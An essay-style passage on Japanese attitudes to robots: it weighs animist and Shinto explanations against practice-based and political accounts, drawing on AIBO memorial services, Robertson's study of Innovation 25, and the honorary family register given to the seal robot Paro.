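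Gygi doubts that the animist tradition is ancient. He argues that the popular picture of Shinto as a peaceful nature religion in which all beings are equal owes much to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s, who were looking for Japan's original religion. Very little is known about early Shinto. He quotes Inken Prohl, a scholar of Japanese religion, who thinks it highly improbable that the ancient Japanese had a belief system that could usefully be called animistic.

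### Practices that make objects seem alive

Gygi accepts that objects in Japan sometimes seem alive to people, but he thinks practices produce this effect, rather than an inherited belief. His examples include Buddhist statues, which priests consecrate in an "eye-opening" ceremony. Worshippers then treat the Buddha as present in the statue. Makers of statues of famous abbots mixed the abbots' ashes into the lacquer and gave the statues crystal eyes, so that they seemed to return the worshipper's gaze.

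People don't expect these statues to move. In a story set in 1082, a priest named Eikan was walking around an altar in worship when the statue of the Buddha Amida stepped down and joined him. Eikan stopped in astonishment, and the statue looked back and told him he was slow. The story treats this as a miracle, which it wouldn't be if people in Japan took it for granted that statues are alive.

Robots can also seem alive for a more ordinary reason: they don't do what people want. Gygi draws on Kubo Akinori's fieldwork among owners of AIBO robot dogs. At one meeting, an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, looked around and pushed its head through. An engineer would blame a faulty sensor, but the owner put it down to the robot's mischievous personality. Some AIBOs also failed to respond to people whose voices had the wrong pitch, which looked like dislike. The owners did not say the robots had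 life, but they found them enigmatic.

People may also like a robot because they think it has no mind. The engineer who developed the android ASUNA recalled a disabled visitor who wept with joy because it looked at them steadily. The visitor was used to people who either looked away or stared, and felt at ease because the android had no hidden judgements.

Gygi's account works best for robots that people know. The survey's respondents had never encountered the robot in the woods or performed a ceremony for it. The account also doesn't directly predict a difference between countries, because Europeans too feel that a car has turned against them when it breaks down. Gygi would need to add that Japan's long history of ceremonies and similar practices affects how people think about unfamiliar machines. That is possible, but he would then be relying partly on the kind of explanation from cultural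 tradition that he criticises.

### Memorial services for AIBO

*Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes memorial services for AIBO robots, which began in 2015. Sony had stopped making AIBO in 2006 and later stopped repairing it. A former employee, Norimatsu Nobuyuki, set up a repair company whose staff speak of "surgery" and "organ donors". Some owners found it hard to give up a broken robot for parts, so Norimatsu asked a Buddhist priest, Ōi Bungen, to hold the services.

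At the service in the spring of 2018, 109 robots stood on an altar in front of about fifty people. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, to comfort the robots' spirits and release them from their bodies. He then read a prayer he had written, in which he mentions Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and declares that inanimate and animate things do not differ. A small humanoid robot recited the closing sutra. Afterwards, the company's employees, who outnumbered the owners, packed the AIBOs into boxes and sent them away to be used for spare parts.

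Participants are less definite about whether robots have souls than photographs of the altar suggest. Ōi's prayer refers to a spirit "seemingly within the machine", and the Japanese phrase leaves open whether there is one. Matsunaga, a media consultant and an early user of companion robots, agreed that his possessions have spirit and said he thinks so "because I want to think so".

Ōi had long studied the Buddhist teaching that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have buddha-nature, but he told the anthropologists that he had not understood it until he encountered AIBO. This reverses the usual explanation, in which the doctrine makes people receptive to robots. White and Katsuno conclude that people learn to sense life in machines, and that Sony's engineers deliberately encouraged this by making AIBO playful and occasionally disobedient.

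The services also don't fit neatly with an objection to harming robots. They express gratitude and grief, and then the robots are sent to be dismantled. The ritual seems to help owners feel that they have treated the robot properly and that it is now acceptable to take it apart. That is quite different from thinking that nobody should damage a robot. White and Katsuno call the services a marginal scene, and we can't infer from a few dozen people at a temple why almost 2,000 survey respondents answered as they did.

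### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the animist account have two quite different replies. Jensen and Blok can reply that the historians misunderstand the aim of *Techno-animism in Japan*, which uses "theoretical experimentation" to try to get past the sharp division between nature and culture in modern Western thought. They avoid the notion of belief because it suggests that local people merely believe things while anthropologists know them. Their project could succeed even if ancient Shinto was nothing like its modern image. But an account that makes no claim about what people in Japan think or feel can't explain why they object to harming robots.

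The other reply makes a weaker claim about people. Yam and colleagues argue that traditions can go on shaping behaviour after people stop believing in them. They point to research in China showing that people in historically rice-growing regions still think differently from people in historically wheat-growing ones. On this view, religious labels are a poor measure of Shinto's influence. Only 2% of the Japanese respondents in the moral care survey called themselves Shinto and about three quarters said they were not religious, but Yam and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 80% of the population takes part in some Shinto practices.

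This is the better reply, and the link between animism and moral care within Japan gives it some support. The support would be stronger if shrine and temple visits were also linked to moral care there, but they were not. A defender can answer that people visit shrines for many reasons, including sightseeing, and that the survey left out the questions about gods in nature on which Japan is most likely to differ from other countries.

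## What did Jennifer Robertson find about the standing of robots in Japan?

Jennifer Robertson found that Japan's government and robot makers tend to imagine robots as members of a traditional Japanese family. She argues that this gives a robot a better claim to belong in Japan than many foreign residents have. Her evidence comes mostly from official plans, publicity and the people who build robots, so it concerns robots' social and legal standing and can't show what ordinary people think robots feel or are owed.

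Robertson is an anthropologist at the University of Michigan who lived in Tokyo as a child. Her *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2017) combines ethnography (spending time with people and observing what they do) with a history of what officials, academics and the media have said about robots. Abaza reports in a review of the book that Robertson started the research in 2006 and did extensive fieldwork in 2007 and 2008. She interviewed roboticists, officials, company staff, academics and consumers, and visited laboratories and industry exhibitions.

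### Robots for a traditional family

Robertson argues that designers and officials use new machines to restore an old social order, a practice she calls "retro-tech". According to Wenger's (2021) *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, her explanation is largely financial. Humanoid robots are expensive to develop, so roboticists depend on the state and on companies for funding, and the robots come to reflect what those funders value.

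Robertson's main example is Innovation 25, a plan to remake Japanese society by 2025 that Prime Minister Abe Shinzō introduced in 2007. According to her summary, quoted in Métraux's (2019) review *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, industrial robots would speed up production, and household robots would look after children and the elderly, making marriage and motherhood more attractive to women. New businesses would provide jobs and exports.

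The plan included an illustrated story about the Inobe family, whose name is short for *inobēshon*, or "innovation". A married couple lives with their children and parents, and a humanoid housekeeper and robotic appliances do the housework and care. The wife can keep her career by working from home. In *Looking Ahead by Going Back* (2018), an essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, Robertson describes the underlying assumption that if robots share the work at home, more women will want to marry, take in their parents and in-laws, and have larger families. She thinks "renovation" is a better word than "innovation", because the plan revives the male-headed household.

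In another review of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Shibe and Tebble add that Robertson found similarities between the plan and wartime right-wing propaganda. She also criticises the government for promoting robots while neglecting day-care centres, which would help women work outside the home.

Innovation 25 is good evidence of what Abe's government wanted, but much weaker evidence of how robots have affected families, because hardly any family had a humanoid housekeeper. When Gray did fieldwork in Japan in spring 2025, the year the Inobes were supposed to be living in, engineers at Waseda University were still working on household and care robots.

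The conservative picture of the family isn't unique to Japan either. Robertson notes that advertisements for Jibo, which an American team introduced in 2014 as "the first family robot", showed the robot in the homes of well-off white couples with children.

### Gender and publicity

Robertson's interviews suggest that most designers of humanoid robots copy stereotypes about men and women without much thought. Actroids, a line of female androids, were meant for jobs such as greeting customers in upmarket shops and museums. Robertson borrows the term "cultural genitals" from Suzanne Kessler and Wendy McKenna, who use it for the outward signs people use to infer someone's sex. A designer who gives a receptionist robot breasts and a soft voice adds these signs to a machine that has no sex.

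Kureha cites Robertson's report that some roboticists repeatedly interrupted her with remarks like "that's a Western way of thinking" when she raised the subject of women's work. They had a convenient way to end the conversation in the contrast between Japan and the West, which the animist explanation also relies on.

Robertson also compared publicity videos with the robots themselves. Companies typically speed up the footage, sometimes by ten to thirty times, and edit it heavily to make movements look smooth. Most of the robots she describes were prototypes that the public encountered only under controlled conditions, in places such as showrooms, science museums and selected nursing homes. The photograph on her book's cover, taken in 2014, shows Wakamaru humanoids in a cage at Osaka University, due to go to a recycling centre.

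This gap affects how we should interpret opinions about robots. Someone who has seen a robot only in edited videos may be judging a machine quite different from the real one. A friendly answer to a survey question might then reflect the editing rather than an attitude that would last through a week with the robot.

### What a family register does

The chapter on robot rights and human rights depends on the *koseki*, the register in which Japanese municipalities record the births, marriages and deaths of Japanese nationals. In *The Robot Koseki*, Jones (2019), who teaches law at Doshisha University in Kyoto, calls the register "family law for everyone else". The Civil Code covers what relatives owe one another, such as child support, while the register lets outsiders check who is related to whom. This matters if they are lending money to a married person or making a contract on behalf of a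 child.

Under the Family Register Act, the basic unit is a married couple and any children with the same surname. The Ministry of Justice is responsible for the system nationally, and local governments run it from day to day. Jones points out that today's family law goes back only to the Civil Code of 1896, which drew heavily on European models, though people sometimes attribute the system's oddities to ancient custom. American officials pushed for changes during the post-war occupation.

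Foreign residents can't have a koseki unless they naturalise, however long they have lived in Japan. This includes many *zainichi* Koreans, whose families have lived there for generations, having come or been brought over when Korea was a Japanese colony.

A koseki differs from a *jūminhyō*, or resident record, which proves where someone lives. Foreign residents can also have a *jūminhyō*. Local governments occasionally issue honorary resident records to animals, statues and cartoon characters. Astro Boy's residence in Niiza is honorary in this way, and in 2003 a ward of Yokohama gave an honorary resident record to Tama-chan, a wild bearded seal.

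### The case of Paro

Paro is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, works at a Japanese national research institute. JAXA's *PARO for Emotional Support* (2019) describes Paro as a medical device for hospitals, hospices and homes for the elderly, and as a companion for people at home. The city of Nanto, in Toyama prefecture, gave Paro a koseki (family register) that listed Shibata as its father.

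Robertson dates the register to 2010 and Kureha to 2011. The earlier date has more support. McCoy (2016) also gives 2010 in *Research*, an account of a talk Robertson gave in Alaska, and adds that the register listed Paro's date of birth as 7 November of that year.

Robertson told the audience in Alaska that the register confirmed "that robots have an avenue to citizenship". This is doubtful as a legal claim, because the Family Register Act provides for married couples and their children, and inventing something doesn't make a person its legal father. The register was probably an honorary gesture without legal force, and Robertson herself calls it "gimmicky". Nanto also had a reason to want the publicity, since Paro's maker is based there.

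Robertson thinks the gimmick is still revealing. She concludes that living with robots in Japan depends on how they are bonded to a family, not on whether they belong to a different "species" from humans. Kureha takes her to mean that Western countries give special treatment to human beings, whereas Japan gives it to members of the Japanese nation, whether human or robot. On this view, membership doesn't depend on being human or being able to feel, and Paro qualifies because it has a Japanese father.

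Robertson's argument doesn't require the register to be legally valid. If officials find it charming to record a machine as somebody's child, but the system excludes a woman whose Korean grandparents settled in Osaka, that suggests something about whom they imagine as part of the nation. She is also right that the exclusion is real, whatever one thinks of the robot.

But the comparison is flawed, because a real koseki proves nationality and family ties that have legal consequences, while Paro's gave it nothing it could use. Shibe and Tebble write that the rules of national membership "grant robots more civil rights than actual humans", which would be true only if honorary documents conferred rights. Tama-chan also fits Robertson's argument less well, because Yokohama honoured the wild seal even though it had no Japanese father. Perhaps local officials like to give documents to popular characters,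 although a resident record is a lesser honour than a place in a family.

The register also doesn't give Paro moral status. It doesn't require anyone to consider Paro's interests, and it wouldn't stop an owner from throwing a Paro away. Paro's place depends entirely on its relation to Shibata, much as Kitano thought an object's spirit depends on its owner.

Jones, by contrast, is interested in the koseki as a model for assigning liability. A robot's manufacturer, programmer, owner and user may all shape its behaviour, so it is often unclear who should pay when it causes harm. Jones proposes a registration system that would treat robots somewhat like permanent children, with identifiable "parents" who are responsible for them. He also asks why, if people worry about the abuse of robots, the law shouldn't let robots or third parties sue the abusers. That would come much closer to treating a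 robot as a moral patient than Paro's register does.

Japanese writing on robot law doesn't generally treat robots as family members with equal standing. Jones describes the fictional laws in *Astro Boy*, under which a robot must call the human who made it "father" but may not go abroad without permission. In 2015, the Keio University professor Shinpo Fumio proposed eight principles for real robots. The first gives humanity priority and forbids robots to become people, and the second requires robots to obey human orders.

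### Are robots only tools?

David Gunkel brought Paro's register into the philosophical debate. According to Kureha, Gunkel used it as his Japanese example when he objected to the British principle that robots are only tools. He thought it ethnocentric to present that principle as universal.

The register is weak support for this. A city can promote a medical device by giving it a birthday and a father without believing it is anything more. If Robertson is right, the case is also better evidence about Japanese nationality than about robots. Even a real disagreement between cultures wouldn't show which side is correct. The British principle is partly meant to keep humans responsible for what robots do, and officials in Nanto could accept that while still being fond of Paro.

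One of Kureha's two objections to praising a supposedly Japanese view of robots is that the praise distracts people from the problems Robertson describes, including sexist design and the exclusion of foreigners. Robertson argues that Japan's strategy of introducing familiar, friendly robots developed alongside its reluctance to accept immigrants. Celebrating the bond between Japanese people and robots could therefore make it harder to solve the labor shortage by admitting more immigrants.

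The other objection is that treating robots as living things may harm the people who do it. Kureha reviews three versions of this worry:

- The psychologist Sherry Turkle argues that people are coming to prefer undemanding conversations with robots to conversations with each other, and that they become lonelier and less empathetic as a result.
- The ethicist Robert Sparrow argues that it is wrong to build robots that seem to love or care about people, because the robots have no such feelings and the people are deceived.
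- Companies could exploit users' attachment. The British principles give the example of a manufacturer that claims a robot has needs or desires which its owner must pay to satisfy.

Kureha doubts that the first two are as serious as they sound. Turkle relies on interviews, and there isn't enough evidence of serious psychological harm. Some studies report benefits for people with dementia and for autistic children who have difficulty communicating. As for deception, many people who behave as though a robot has a mind deny that it has one when asked. Kureha thinks they are probably playing along, as people do with fiction.

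He makes an exception for children and people with dementia, who may really be fooled. The exception is important because hospitals and homes for the elderly use Paro for therapy, and if deception is a problem for anyone, it is likely to be one for some of these patients.

Kureha thinks that people everywhere treat robots a bit like animals, that this is usually harmless, and that we can deal with the harmful cases one by one. But since the tendency needs such precautions, Kureha thinks we shouldn't praise it without qualification. I think this is reasonable, though it still allows us to encourage the tendency where it clearly helps someone.

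### Reviewers, and Robertson's own use of Shinto

Reviewers mostly praised the book's account of how new technology can support old values. In *An Anthropology of the Japanese Robot* (2018), Kovacic writes that its main contribution is to show that robots in Japan help revive imperial-era ideas of family and society. Wenger admired the comparison between real and imagined robots, but wanted the book to engage more with other scholars of gender and disability.

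Borthwick (2020) is more critical in another review of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*. Much of the book's argument rests on media texts, many of them from the government, and government texts unsurprisingly reflect the government's ideology. Borthwick counts only two sustained ethnographic descriptions in the book, one of Robertson's trial of a robotic exoskeleton and one of her visit to a prototype "Robot City". Shibe and Tebble also object to the focus on government and to broad statements about how "the Japanese" see the world.

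These criticisms concern the main limit of the evidence. The fact that a cabinet office published a comic about a family with a robot does not show that the comic persuaded its readers. Researchers would have to ask the readers, or watch what they do with a robot at home.

In articles from 2007, 2010 and 2014, Robertson explained the image of robots as benign living beings by appealing to Shinto, which she called "native animistic beliefs". Gygi found these passages almost identical and objects that she assumes an unbroken tradition for which there is little evidence. Abaza's summary suggests that Robertson again connects the perception of robots as living things to Shinto in her book.

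Robertson's analysis of Innovation 25 doesn't depend on this claim, but the two are in some tension. If Shinto already includes every robot in the living world, it is unclear why a robot would need a Japanese father to belong. Gygi also argues that the story of an ancient animism underlying modern technology repeats the government's branding of Japan as a "robot kingdom". Robertson may therefore have helped to spread part of the image she criticises.

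### Who produces the image of a robot-loving nation?

The state has had economic reasons to promote this image. *Robots of the Rising Sun* (The American Interest, 2010) reports that Japan's economy ministry forecast that the country's robot industry would dominate the world market this century, as its car industry had forty years earlier. Kureha cites research by Cosima Wagner (2009) and Kovacic (2018) that found that government, industry and universities advertised Japanese culture as specially suited to robots while trying to increase demand for them.

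Gray's *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (2026) summarises related work on roboticists. Selma Šabanović (2014) showed that researchers construct stories about Japanese uniqueness and base their work on them. Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White (2023) found that Japanese engineers have focused more on giving robots *kokoro*, or heart, than on cognition. Katsuno and White interpret this practice as both political and technical, because it marks Japanese robotics as different from robotics elsewhere.

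Gray thinks such critics have been too quick to treat what roboticists say as a story to debunk. In Gray's account, the engineers' remarks about Shinto, care and coexistence express sincere commitments that guide what they build. The two views are compatible, since an engineer can believe a story that also attracts funding. But the engineers' sincerity doesn't make the story an accurate description of the public.

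Kureha warns that the image could eventually harm the roboticists who promote it. As social robots spread, people who dislike them may seize on poorly supported claims that the robots damage users' minds. Roboticists will find it harder to demand evidence for those claims if they have spent years repeating a poorly supported claim themselves.

Gray also describes Robot Friendly, a project started outside the government in 2020 to give robots a place in society. It provides shops and cafés with a blue sticker to show that customers may bring their robots in. Its founder, Tomomi Ota, has lived with the humanoid robot Pepper since 2014. Robot owners wanted the scheme because they were unsure whether they would be welcome and worried that other customers would complain. Their worries suggest that not everyone in Japan is comfortable around robots.

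One of the project's ambassadors, an older man in Tokyo, lives with his wife and a small companion robot called SAKURA. He told Gray that he couldn't imagine life without SAKURA. When Gray asked whether the robot has a heart or soul, he said, "I feel it", and added that he knows a computer creates it. He is an enthusiast who volunteers for a robot project, so we can't infer from his answer what other people think.
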